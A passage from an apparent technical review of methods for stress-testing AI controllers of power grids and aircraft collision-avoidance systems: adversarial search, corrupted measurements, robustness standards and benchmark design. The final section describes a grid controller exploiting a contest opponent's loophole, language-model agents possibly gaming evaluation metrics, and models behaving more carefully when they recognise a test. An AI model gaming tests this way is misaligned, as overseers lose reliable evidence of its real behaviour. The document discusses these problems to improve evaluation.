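where each result is the bonus if that system fails, or minus its miss distance if it doesn't. The reward is therefore highest when the new system fails, the old one stays far from failure and both runs are likely.

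Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not. They kept the ten best runs from each encounter, 27,000 in all. Only 28 of these runs contained such a near collision, and they came from ten encounters. They then searched for the reverse case and found 39 near collisions, from 22 encounters, that occurred only with TCAS.

The difference is consistent with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall. Counting encounters gives a better comparison than counting near collisions, because several near collisions from the same starting position may be almost identical. Neither count measures how often each system would fail in service.

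ACAS X tends to give its instructions later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS instructed both aircraft early enough to keep them apart, but ACAS X did not. Lee and colleagues judged that all the situations in which only ACAS X failed are rare in operation.

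One of the TCAS failures began with two aircraft approaching almost head-on at the same altitude. They crossed in altitude just as TCAS issued its instructions, so following the instructions brought them closer together. TCAS reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots could respond. They came too close during a third crossing. A grid assistant could cause a similar swing if its advice suits the power flows at 15:00 but operators don't carry it out until 15:10.

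Once the two systems act differently, the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour, just as it can produce different disturbances in the 118-bus benchmark. A search that rewards any gap between the systems may therefore find cases where the old system was just luckier. The team can check by replaying the exact pilot behaviour from one run with the other system, wherever the instructions leave the pilots free to choose.

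### Thousands of failures from a few causes

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The software was part of a commercial system still in development. They counted a failure whenever a predicted turn's length differed by more than ten feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. The search chose the winds and 12 waypoints for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

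| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 |
| Random sampling | 5 |
| Routes from a real navigation database | 0 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a probability distribution to the runs that came closest to failure and samples from it again.

Many of the 4,394 failures had the same cause, two consecutive waypoints in the same place. In another case, two waypoints lay about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran roughly three nautical miles too far. After about 500 runs, the search had found failures it could repeat, and most of the remaining runs were variations of them. Developers learn more from the number of distinct causes than from the number of failures, but someone has to group the failures to count the causes. They may also ask whether a real flight plan would ever contain such waypoints, since the sampled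 real routes produced no failures.

Moss and colleagues also changed the reward to include severity. After a failure, it was

100 × (log-likelihood + severity)

and otherwise it was the log-likelihood minus the miss distance. The factor of 100 is meant as a bonus, but it does the opposite when the sum in brackets is negative. A mild failure with a log-likelihood of −200 and a severity of 50 would score −15,000. A near miss with the same log-likelihood and a miss distance of 10 would score −210. The search would then avoid mild failures, so a team using such a reward should calculate a few cases by hand before running it.

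### Searching a power grid

Power-grid researchers have developed their own methods for each of the three goals. They designed most of these methods to find weaknesses in the grid itself, without an AI system operating it.

#### The most likely overload

*Predicting Failures in Power Grids* (Chertkov, Pan and Stepanov, 2010) looks for the most probable pattern of demand that a grid cannot supply. The paper calls such patterns instantons, a term from physics. For each pattern, an optimisation program using DC power flow sets the generators to minimise unmet demand. If some customers still have to lose power, the pattern counts as a failure.

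Chertkov and colleagues assume that demand at each bus varies around its average along a bell curve, independently of the other buses. The most likely failure is then the one with the smallest value of

(demand₁/average₁ − 1)² + (demand₂/average₂ − 1)² + …

Chertkov and colleagues tested the method on a model of Guam's grid with 103 buses and 116 lines. One hundred searches from different starting points found only eight distinct instantons. In most of them, demand was unusual at just one or two buses, and three buses accounted for 86 of the 100 results. When they halved average demand at five of the eight problem buses, the most likely failures became less likely and moved elsewhere. The results give engineers a short list of places to watch or strengthen.

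On a second test network, some failures involved less demand than usual at certain buses. To see how this can happen, suppose a power plant supplies two towns over identical lines, and a third line connects the towns. The third line has the same reactance as the others but a limit of 10 MW. If both towns use 90 MW, nothing flows between them. If one town's demand falls to 45 MW, 15 MW flows through that town to the other and overloads the third line. Stress tests that only raise demand would miss this failure.

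The method's main weakness is its assumption that buses vary independently, and Chertkov and colleagues warn that their conclusions may depend on it. Suppose demand at each of Guam's 80 demand points typically varies by 10%. A hot day that raises demand by 10% everywhere gives a sum of squared changes of 0.8, while a 40% surge at a single point gives 0.16. Under the model, the hot day would be about 80 trillion times less likely than the surge, although hot days are common.

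Because the optimisation program reacts perfectly, an instanton is a failure that no operator could have prevented within the model. Chertkov and colleagues designed the search to work with other tests of failure, so a team could replace the program with an AI assistant to look for the assistant's failures.

#### The worst attack

An attacker-defender model looks for the outages that do the most damage even when the operator responds as well as possible:

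maximise over outages of up to k elements [minimise over responses (supply lost)]

In the three-line example with D connected, suppose the attacker can remove two lines. Losing A and B leaves C and D, which can carry 650 MW if someone immediately disconnects enough customers. The best possible response therefore loses 400 MW. The assistant lost all 1,050 MW, so 650 MW of the damage was avoidable. This comparison separates harm caused by the grid's design from harm a better assistant could have prevented.

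With DC power flow, the defender's best response is a linear optimisation problem, and standard methods can combine it with the attacker's choice into a single problem. An AI assistant's behaviour can rarely be written as such equations, so the team has to simulate the assistant's response to each attack separately. The result also depends on which actions are available to the defender in the model. Chertkov and colleagues let generators run at any level down to zero, which many real generators cannot do, and note that this detail had mattered in an earlier attacker-defender study.

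These models suit deliberate attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose lines at random. They are less useful for storms and worn-out equipment, since they give the same weight to a common pair of outages and an almost impossible one.

#### Many dangerous outage sets

Sometimes engineers want a large collection of failures to see which lines appear in many of them. *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests* (Clarfeld and Eppstein, 2019) searches an artificial grid modelled on the western United States, with 10,000 buses and 12,706 lines and transformers. The grid has about 81 million possible pairs of outages and 342 billion triples. The paper's approach comes from group testing, which began with a wartime proposal to mix blood samples from several soldiers and test the mixture for syphilis, so that one negative result would clear the whole group.

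An algorithm named Random Chemistry searches for small sets of power grid elements whose disconnection causes a large blackout, meaning the loss of at least 5% of demand. It starts by disconnecting 96 random elements at once. If this doesn't cause a large blackout, it draws another set. If it does, the algorithm tries random subsets of 48 until one also causes a large blackout, then repeats this with subsets of 24, 16, 11, 8 and 5. Finally, it tests the pairs, triples and sets of four within the last five elements to find the smallest set that still causes a large blackout.

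About 97% of the starting sets caused no large blackout. Even counting the simulations spent on those sets, the algorithm typically needed only 68 for each dangerous set it found. A rival algorithm needed 56 but took 149 seconds rather than 134, because more of its simulations ended in blackouts. With 96 elements out, the blackout simulations took about 28 times as long as the others.

The method can miss dangerous sets. Removing extra lines sometimes splits the grid into parts that keep working separately, which hides a pair that would have caused a blackout by itself. The collection also underrepresents some elements. An earlier study had identified every dangerous pair on this grid, and the most common element appeared in 30% of them but in only about 20% of the pairs that Random Chemistry found. Engineers who used the collection to decide which line to reinforce would underestimate that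 element's importance.

### Generators that learn to produce failures

A search has to be rerun for every new operating state. Newer methods instead train a model once to generate scenarios likely to cause failure in any state. Several use diffusion models, which also generated the synthetic grids in the earlier stress tests.

In *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening*, Tran, Muknahallipatna and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model to generate high-risk outage scenarios for the current demand and generation. They rank outages by how close each one brings the grid to voltage collapse. The ranking has to change with the grid's state because an outage that is harmless at night may be dangerous at the evening peak.

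*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) extends this idea to several simultaneous outages. A screening model trained only on single outages helps select high-risk combinations for training the diffusion generator. An AC power flow calculation then checks every combination the generator proposes. Across 200 operating states on each of four standard test grids, the proposed combinations were on average more severe than the same number of random ones.

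Because of the AC check, an error by the generator wastes a simulation but does not create a false alarm. However, the severity comparison includes only outages for which the power-flow equations have a solution. The excluded outages may include the voltage collapses that engineers most need to find, so a team should examine them separately. Uniform random sampling is also an easy baseline to beat. Both studies look for weaknesses in the grid, and neither tests how an AI operator would respond.

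#### How many kinds of failure does a generator miss?

A generator may produce many failures of one kind and none of another. Checking for this requires a good sample of real failures for comparison, which takes a lot of computing time to collect. For *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) used a computer cluster for three weeks to simulate a self-driving car at a junction. The disturbances were errors in the car's measurements of one other vehicle, which could approach from any of four directions. They then trained a generator for each direction. The last column shows how much of the variety in the simulated failures the generator reproduced, as a score with a maximum of 1.

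| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions, random simulation | Collisions, diffusion generator | Variety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21% | 0.80 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 0.0092% | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 |

For the south, random simulation needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions. After 16 hours of training, about one in five of the generator's proposals caused a collision, while the cross-entropy method found none. For the north, the generator took 90 hours to train and raised the collision rate only about sixfold, while the cross-entropy method reached a higher rate of 1.3%. A learned generator is therefore most worthwhile when failures are extremely rare.

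The score of 0.43 for the west is more worrying for a validation team, because the generator missed much of the variety there. Detecting this required three weeks of random simulation. The cross-entropy method scored even lower, at 0.24, probably because it assumes that failures cluster in one bell-shaped group.

#### Surrogates that improve during testing

A surrogate can predict which scenarios will cause a failure, so that the team runs only those on the real simulator. Its training data often come from an older or different system, whose weak points may differ. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrain the surrogate with the new system's results after every 5,000 tests. They also choose a fixed share of scenarios at random.

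They tried this on three simple simulated tasks, none of them from infrastructure. In one, software controls three hunters chasing a moving target and fails if the target escapes. The table shows the surrogate before testing and after 150,000 tests with different shares of random scenarios.

| Share of random scenarios | Flagged scenarios that really fail | Failing scenarios that the surrogate flags |
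|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 6% | 56% |
| None | 35% | 10% |
| One fifth | 25% | 24% |
| Half | 15% | 42% |

Without random scenarios, the surrogate's warnings were right much more often, but it missed 90% of failing scenarios. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing one fifth of the scenarios at random when many tests are possible. They point out that random scenarios will eventually reach every kind of failure, but this can take a long time. With 150,000 tests, the 30,000 random ones have only a 3% chance of finding a failure that occurs in one scenario in a million.

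### When a search finds nothing

The ACAS X search found no near collision in 82 of its 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether a near collision was impossible in those encounters or the search missed one. The algorithm may have run out of time, or it may have kept refining a path that did not end in a near collision and never tried one that did. Methods that check every possible state can prove that no failure exists, but they usually work only on simplified models of a large system.

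A team can still make an empty result more informative by repeating the search with different starting points and algorithms and reporting how many runs each search used. As with a stress set, it can also test the search on a copy of the system with a known fault, such as an assistant that never reacts to the loss of line D.

Even a successful search gives limited information about overall risk. Koren and colleagues note that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other one. This holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and the limit applies to each failure separately. If 1,000 different failure sequences each have a probability of 1 in 20,000, the total risk is 5%.

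All these results also depend on the disturbance model. In the example at the start, B had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing after A. Suppose the same storm threatens both lines and raises that chance to 1 in 50, while D is unaffected. The sequence A then B now has a probability of 1 in 5,000, four times that of A then D, so the worse of the two failures is also the more likely, even though the grid and the assistant haven't changed. A team should therefore repeat the search with several plausible sets of probabilities, especially for outages that share a cause.

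The search cannot find a failure caused by a disturbance that the model leaves out, however the probabilities are set. In the ACAS X study, every sensor was free of noise, so the search could not have found a near collision caused by a faulty measurement.

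## Corrupting the measurements the AI receives

Bad measurements need a separate test because they can make the AI fail while the network behaves as before. Suppose line A on the three-line grid is out and 1,050 MW is flowing to the city. Lines B and C carry 525 MW each, 25 MW over their limits. If their meters read 10% low, the assistant receives 472.5 MW for each line and has no reason to act. Both lines trip 15 minutes later, although the assistant would have easily handled the overload with correct readings.

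Readings can be missing, wrong by accident or altered on purpose. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that several studies by one of the university's laboratories have shown that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems.

To test for this, a simulator has to keep two versions of the network's state. It uses the true version to calculate what happens and gives the AI the altered one. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) writes the true state as s and the set of false states that the test permits as Ξ(s). The set can limit each reading separately, for example to within 10% of its true value. It can also limit the combined size of all the errors, usually measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. By that measure, a limit of 10 units allows an error of 10 in one reading or an error of 1 in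 each of 100 readings.

### Three perturbation agents on a 14-bus grid

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), of the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, built a test of this kind for *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. The systems under test are controllers that use reinforcement learning to relieve congestion, and the test runs on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op. Three perturbation agents alter the controller's inputs but leave the simulated network alone, unlike an opponent that causes outages:

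- The first introduces random faults with a set probability, as failing sensors or communication links might.
- The second uses gradients, which measure how strongly the controller's output responds to a small change in each input, to find the small changes that matter most.
- The third learns by trial and error when to interfere. Timing matters because a false reading that is harmless at 03:00 may hide an overload at the evening peak.

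The study limits manipulation to 10%, a figure taken from *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which examined similar controllers under data errors and cyberattack. A limit makes the test more realistic because an operator's routine checks catch large changes more easily. But the trained agent can also act outside this limit by replacing a reading with zero or a very large number, so its results describe a different threat from a subtle 10% change.

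All three agents are evaluation tools with direct access to the simulator's data, so the results do not show how easily anyone could alter readings in a real control room.

### Measuring the damage

Tjhay and colleagues measure the effects in several ways. The table gives simplified versions of six measures.

| Measure | Simplified formula |
|---|---|
| Lost reward | reward with true data − reward with altered data |
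| Changed decisions | steps where the action differs / all steps |
| Similarity of actions | settings the two actions share / settings in either action |
| Steps survived | steps survived with altered data / steps survived with true data |
| Vulnerability of an input | decisions that change when the input is altered / times it is altered |
| Area between reward curves | sum of (normal reward − reward with altered data) over the disruption and recovery |

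Suppose the assistant would normally connect line D, but with altered data it connects D and also cuts wind power. The decision has changed, but the two actions share one of two settings, so their similarity is 0.5. If the assistant instead left D idle and cut wind power, the similarity would be 0.

Once one decision changes, the two runs are in different states, so later differences may not come from the false data. The team can avoid this by giving the controller both versions of the data at every step, comparing the two actions, and applying only the one based on the altered data.

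The share of changed decisions can mislead without the reward and survival results beside it. An assistant that ignores its meters and never acts would score a perfect 0%, and a high share may be harmless because two different actions may work equally well. Anyone comparing lost reward with the published results should check the sign, because the study's tables use the opposite sign to its formula.

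With random faults at 20% probability, the controller survived for about 95% of its normal time. That average could mean that every run ended 5% early, or that 19 runs in 20 were unaffected and one collapsed immediately. The second would worry an operator much more, so a team should report the whole spread of survival times. Random faults are also the mildest of the three threats in principle, because they aren't chosen to cause harm.

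The weak points were the readings from power lines and the load reading at substation 9. A developer could add a second meter at substation 9, check the load reading against those nearby, or train the controller to rely on that reading less. The finding applies to one controller on a very small grid, and a retrained version may depend on different inputs. A controller that relieves congestion also needs to rely on line readings to some extent, because it has to react when a line is overloaded.

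### Robustness and resilience

The first five measures mainly describe robustness, which means that performance holds up while the data are bad. The area between reward curves describes resilience, which means that performance recovers after a drop.

In an invented example, two controllers normally earn a reward of 100 at every step, and one false reading arrives at step 2.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
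|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second controller | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The first controller loses 60, 40 and 20 points, and the second loses 20 points at each of six steps, so the area between the controller's curve and the normal one is 120 in both cases. The second is more robust, because its reward never falls below 80. The first is more resilient, because it is back to normal by step 5, while the second may have made a switching decision that it never reverses. The area doesn't show this difference, so the team should also report the deepest drop and the time to recover.

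Lizos, Maglaras and colleagues (2025) use a related measure for AI-run mobile networks in *Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats*. Their resilience index is

average performance during the disruption window / normal performance

and they require at least 0.85. Over steps 2 to 7, both controllers in the example score 0.80 and fail. If the window runs for another six steps and nothing else changes, the first controller rises to 0.90 and passes, while the second stays at 0.80. A team therefore has to fix the length of the window before the test, or it could turn a failure into a pass by waiting longer.

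Some researchers use "robustness" and "resilience" differently. *Brittle by Design?* (2026), which tests software that coordinates missions, uses "robustness" for performance across different scenarios and conditions. One of its agents did well when trained and tested with a fire starting in one place, but did badly when the starting point varied. In that paper, resilience concerns disruptions during a mission, such as lost equipment or delayed messages. In the Georgia Tech report, the cybersecurity researcher Saman Zonouz calls resilience "the right frame", but he means a grid that keeps working safely even if its AI fails. A grid could be resilient in this sense even if its controller recovered slowly, provided operators could manage without the controller. A test report should therefore state whether it measured the recovery of the controller or of the grid.

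### Testing samples and proving limits

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives little detail on how to measure it. International standards are more specific. ISO/IEC 24029-2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published for neural networks, defines four properties:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change.
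- Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output.
- Reachability is whether the AI's repeated decisions can lead to a given set of states, such as a blackout.

The 14-bus measures correspond roughly to the standard's criteria. The share of changed decisions is about stability, the similarity of actions about sensitivity, the vulnerability of each input about relevance, and survival about reachability. The standard requires more than the study's simulations can provide, because its criteria must hold throughout a defined range of inputs, not just for a set of examples. Checking this needs formal verification, which ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

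The three-line grid shows the limits of what could be proved about the assistant. Suppose it acts whenever a line's reading exceeds the line's 500 MW limit, and readings can be wrong by up to 10% either way. It will never act on a flow below about 455 MW, because a reading 10% too high would still be under 500 MW, and it will always act on a flow above about 556 MW, because a reading 10% too low would still be over 500 MW. Between those values, an error of 10% or less can reverse the decision, however well the developers trained the assistant. No assistant that reacts to overloads can therefore meet a requirement that such errors never change its decisions.

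If the assistant uses a safety margin and acts on any reading of 450 MW or more, it catches every real overload, but it may also act when the true flow is only 410 MW. The operator has to decide how many needless interventions to accept to avoid a missed overload.

A draft companion standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical tests, which sample the range of inputs. It requires teams to set thresholds before the assessment and to test both single errors and meaningful combinations of them. It also warns that sampling can miss sequences of decisions that lead to a dangerous state, a limitation that adversarial search shares.

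### Noise, wrong models and other networks

Ordinary measurement noise may matter less than a wrong model of the network. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, using the layout of a real German grid and simulated future demand from electric cars and heat pumps. Their controller receives measurements from only 10% of the buses. A classifier decides whether a voltage or line limit is being broken. If so, a second program cuts solar output, car charging or heat-pump use.

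The researchers added noise to the readings but applied each action to the true state of the grid. In a separate test, they trained the system on a grid model whose line properties were typically off by about 5%, then tested it on the correct grid.

| Test condition | Reduction in the size of violations | Violations the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate readings and model | 98.9% | 0.3% |
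| Half the standard noise | 98.9% | 0.7% |
| Standard noise, based on the manufacturer's figures | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Wrong grid model | 79.6% | 9.2% |

Random errors partly cancel out, but a wrong model can push every decision in the same direction. Here it made the controller cut too little power, though a different wrong model might have made it cut too much. The noise results cover only normal sensor error, so they don't show how the controller would respond to a meter that is stuck, silent or manipulated.

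The missed violations also matter for choosing what to test. The controller acts only on violations that the classifier passes on, so testing the controller alone would have left out 119 violations that the classifier missed.

In telecoms, Lizos and colleagues simulated attacks on 5G and 6G networks and found that their protected system recovered better and lost less service than the alternatives. It combines anomaly detection, backup routes, voting among several AI controllers and a return to earlier settings when something goes wrong. The attacks can affect equipment as well as data. The simulations are a reasonable test of the whole system, but they cannot isolate how well the AI copes with false measurements.

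The published work has no comparable figures for railways, air traffic or water. AI4REALNET has perturbation agents for all three of its sectors, but the progress report on CORDIS gives no results for rail or air traffic. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, identifies the scarcity of data on harsh conditions as one difficulty and attributes it to privacy rules, limited infrastructure and the rarity of the events. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* lists traffic density, the geometry of conflicts, weather and sector boundaries as its scenario settings. Varying these makes the traffic harder to handle, but testing false data would also require showing an aircraft in the wrong place on the controller's screen.

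### Should bad-data detection be part of the test?

Transmission control rooms already check their measurements. A program called a state estimator finds the network state that best fits all the readings, then looks for readings that do not fit. On the three-line grid with A out, B and C are identical, so each should carry half the total. Suppose the meter on B reads 472.5 MW, C reads 525 MW and the total reads 1,050 MW. If all three meters have a typical error of 10 MW, the best fit is 516.25 MW per line. The test statistic is

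(43.75/10)² + (8.75/10)² + (17.5/10)² ≈ 23

where each bracket holds the gap between a reading and the best fit, divided by the typical error. Normal errors would push this above 9.2 only 1% of the time, so the program raises an alarm. B's reading fits worst. Once the program removes it, the other two agree on 525 MW per line, and the assistant receives the correct flow.

If the test included error detection, many simple faults would never reach the AI. The trained agent's zeros and very large values would probably be among the first removed, so a test without detection may overstate the danger from that agent. Small errors and errors that agree with one another would still get through. For example, if all three meters read 10% low, they show 472.5, 472.5 and 945 MW. The first two readings still add up to the third, so the overload stays hidden.

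Detection can also make things worse by rejecting good data. Suppose line D is connected and carrying 150 MW, but it has no meter and the estimator's records show it as idle. The meters correctly show 450 MW each on B and C and a total of 1,050 MW. The program calculates that the total should be 900 MW, so it discards the one reading that reveals D. The assistant then works with a transfer 150 MW too low and would underestimate the effect of losing D, a failure that a test of the AI alone could never find.

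Hu and colleagues show that the data-processing step can greatly affect how long a controller survives. Besides the learned controllers in their stress test, they ran a simple rule-based controller on 15 paired scenarios. It survived an average of 1,337 steps with an uncorrected demand forecast, 2,261 with a corrected estimate and 2,540 with the true values. The correction reduced the error in the demand data by only about 20% but increased average survival by 69%.

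For the learned controllers, the correction recovered about 63% of the reward lost to bad demand data in normal conditions and about 83% when demand varied more. All of those runs in normal conditions had lasted to the end, so measuring only survival would have shown no benefit. The correction combines the forecast with noisy measurements and is not designed to catch manipulation. The researchers also made the test easier by supplying the correct size of the measurement noise, which a control room would have to estimate.

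A test team should run the same scenarios with and without the operator's software for detecting corrupted data. The run without it shows how much the AI depends on clean data and which inputs need protection. The run with it is closer to real service and is the better basis for a release decision, provided the test uses the control room's actual software, including its delays and outdated records. A third run, in which the detection software has failed, would show whether the AI and the operators can manage without it.

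Some systems also check their own predictions. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026), a controller makes several estimates of how well an action will turn out. If they disagree too much, the situation is probably unlike its training data, and a slower, more cautious optimisation program takes over. Under the draft ISO/IEC standard, a system can also achieve robustness by handing over to a human operator. The test then has to measure how reliably the system detects when a handover is needed.

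A fallback helps only if it receives accurate information. If Zhang's cautious program receives the same false readings as the AI, it may calculate a cautious response to conditions that don't exist. Handovers also interrupt operators. A check that raises a false alarm 1% of the time and runs every five minutes would interrupt an operator needlessly about three times a day, and an operator who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may dismiss a real one.

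## When the system learns the test

A controller's test scores can improve because it has become safer or because it has become better suited to the test, and the scores look the same either way. The second explanation becomes more likely as developers rerun the same test, because they learn a little more from each run about what earns points.

Some fitting to a test is harmless. The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues built for the 118-bus benchmark stores 246 arrangements of one substation, all for the planned outage of one line. Grid operators also prepare for outages they know are dangerous, so these stored arrangements would help on a real network with the same weak point. Fitting becomes a problem when a controller relies on something that exists only in the test.

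### An opponent that cancels its own attacks

The benchmark's opponent has a hidden schedule of roughly five attacks a week for each of the three regions. When an attack is due, the opponent cancels it if any line it can attack in that region is out of service. It also leaves its countdown at zero, so it uses up another scheduled attack at every five-minute step until the line returns or the schedule is empty. If one line is out for half an hour at the right moment, that could prevent every remaining attack on that region for the week.

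Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed their controller to use this rule by keeping one attackable line per region switched off. They chose these lines in advance, looking for those whose loss would add least to peak loading elsewhere without splitting the network. The controller opens them whenever peak loading is at or below 95%. It simulates most of its other actions before taking them, but not this one.

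| Over 764 scenarios | Opening the lines | Not opening them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks carried out | 62 | 2,378 |
| Scenarios completed | 706 | 679 |

The tactic let the controller complete 60 scenarios that it otherwise failed, but the controller also failed 33 that it completed without the tactic, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The net gain of 27 scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007 in the McNemar test).

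The comparison also leaves half of the tactic in place. Even when the controller doesn't open lines itself, it avoids reconnecting a line that is the only one out in its region, unless the network is overloaded. A line damaged in one attack can therefore stay out and block the next attacks. This probably explains why the 2,378 attacks average about three per scenario, or one per region, although about 16 were scheduled per scenario.

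An assistant that uses this tactic on the three-line grid gives up N-1 security. Suppose 900 MW is flowing to the city, each line can carry 500 MW, and the opponent cancels its attack if any line is out. An assistant that keeps C switched off puts 450 MW on each of A and B and passes every test, because no attack ever comes. On a real grid, lightning can still strike A. Line B then has to carry 900 MW and trips. With C in service, the same strike would have left 450 MW on each remaining line.

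Krame Kadurha and colleagues likewise write that their attack counts measure exposure rather than how well the controller withstands an attack, and that an attacker able to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy. They describe the tactic in their abstract, but a learning algorithm could find it by trial and error, and its developers might never notice.

A small change to the rule would have closed the loophole. Grid2Op's published code for a very similar opponent cancels the attack only if all the attackable lines are out. Otherwise, the opponent attacks one that is still in service. Grid2Op also publishes a regional version, which runs one such opponent per area. It is unclear why the contest's rule was different.

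Contest organisers often reveal the opponent so that entrants can train against it. CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the page for an earlier grid contest, said the organisers would disclose the opponent to entrants. According to Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling*, that opponent could attack ten listed lines for four hours at a time, with at least a day between attacks. Entrants could prepare for those ten lines and neglect the rest. On a real grid, that is reasonable only if the other lines are much less likely to fail.

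### Opponents that nobody can beat

An opponent can also be too harsh for a test to reveal much. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) tested several controllers on a 14-bus grid, with and without an opponent that disconnects lines, in scenarios of about four weeks each. The "greedy" controller simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one that leaves the lowest peak loading.

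| Controller | Completed, no opponent | Completed, opponent | Average time survived, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Learned, trained without opponent | 78.6% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Learned, trained with opponent | 35.4% | 0% | 5.7% |

With the opponent, even the greedy controller lasted only two and a half days on average. Survival times still differ a little between controllers, but they do not show whether a better controller could have survived. Van der Sar and colleagues cite another study that limited which lines its opponent could attack, because it found the network almost impossible to operate with certain lines out. They suggest repeating their own tests with a more balanced opponent.

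Tuning a controller against such an opponent can make it worse in ordinary conditions. Van der Sar and colleagues limited the greedy controller to nine actions instead of 133. It then survived slightly longer against the opponent, 9.9% of the time instead of 9.0%, but without the opponent it completed only 19% of scenarios instead of all of them. A team that tested only with the opponent would have chosen the smaller set of actions. Training the learned controller against the opponent also came with a large loss in ordinary conditions and a gain of one percentage point in survival time, although the two versions used somewhat different training settings.

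Before using an opponent, a team can check whether any permitted response would keep the grid running through each outage the opponent may cause. If none would, the outage belongs in a separate list of network weaknesses. The check has to cover the full duration of the outage. Grid2Op's documentation gives the example of a battery that can relieve an overload at any single moment but runs empty before the line is back in service.

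### Choosing the luckiest version

Repeated testing can inflate a score even if the opponent is fair and nobody looks for loopholes. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions of their controller on the contest's 208 validation scenarios and used the results to decide which parts to keep. If 14 versions are equally good, the highest score is due to luck, which will not carry over to new scenarios. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting to the validation set.

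A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each version would complete 88% of scenarios in the long run. In a random set of 208, the number completed has a standard deviation of about 4.7. The best of the 14 versions will then beat its own long-run average by about

1.70 × 4.7 × √(1 − r)

scenarios. The highest of 14 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.70 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation r between the versions' results accounts for shared difficulty, which cancels as it does in paired runs. For the controller with and without its dispatch program, r was about 0.5. The winner would therefore look five or six scenarios better than it is.

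Overfitting is one possible reason for the entry's unexplained fall from 72.93 in validation to 64.39 in the final test, but the evidence for it is weak. The entry completed more scenarios in the final test, whereas it would usually complete fewer after an inflated validation result. Random variation in the score also seems too small to explain the drop. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared two settings on the validation scenarios, the difference had a standard error of about 1.3 points. Picking the best of 14 versions that differ by similar amounts would inflate the score by less than two points, compared with the drop of 8.5. The effect could be larger, because the versions may have differed more than the two settings did and the developers could learn from each result before building the next version.

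Reporting a training run's peak score can have a similar effect. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, held out 10% of their 1,004 scenarios on a 14-bus grid. Their best design survived 98.43% of the time, but this figure averages the peak scores of four training runs. Performance fluctuates during training, so a peak is partly luck. A stricter test would choose one version first, then run it on scenarios that played no part in the choice.

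### Language-model agents

An agent that can write and run code might be able to change the test instead of improving its work. OpenAirInterface's *The AI Telco Engineer* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents design wireless algorithms by trial and error. The agents work in isolated containers and cannot alter the evaluation's code or data, a restriction meant "to prevent metric gaming". This precaution is sensible, but it does not stop a system from exploiting a badly designed test. The line-withholding controller, for example, avoided almost every attack without touching the opponent's code.

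A pass rate can also mislead when the fault is in the software around the model. Tsybina and colleagues asked their grid-planning agent to find every bus that could host a new load. The version using a DeepSeek model succeeded in five of ten attempts and left out the load's reactive power in the other five. The logs show that the agent detected the mistake and sent a corrected request, but a cache treated it as a repeat and returned the old answer. The score alone would have suggested that the model could not correct itself. A cache could also create an undeserved pass by returning a correct answer from an earlier attempt.

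A language model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in service. Safety researchers have reported that some general-purpose models can often tell test prompts from ordinary use. Evidence about agents doing grid work is hard to find, and Tsybina and colleagues did not examine the question. The standard test grids would offer plenty of clues, since they have been public for decades and are probably in a model's training data.

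A team could look for this by giving the agent the same task twice, once on a well-known test grid and once with the buses renamed and the request written as an operator would write it. If the agent checks for outages only in the first case, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in service. If it behaves the same way in both cases, the result is less conclusive, because the agent may have recognised both as tests. The question hardly matters for controllers that follow fixed numerical rules. The line-withholding controller did not need to recognise anything, because its designers had built the opponent's rule into it.

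### Testing the remedies

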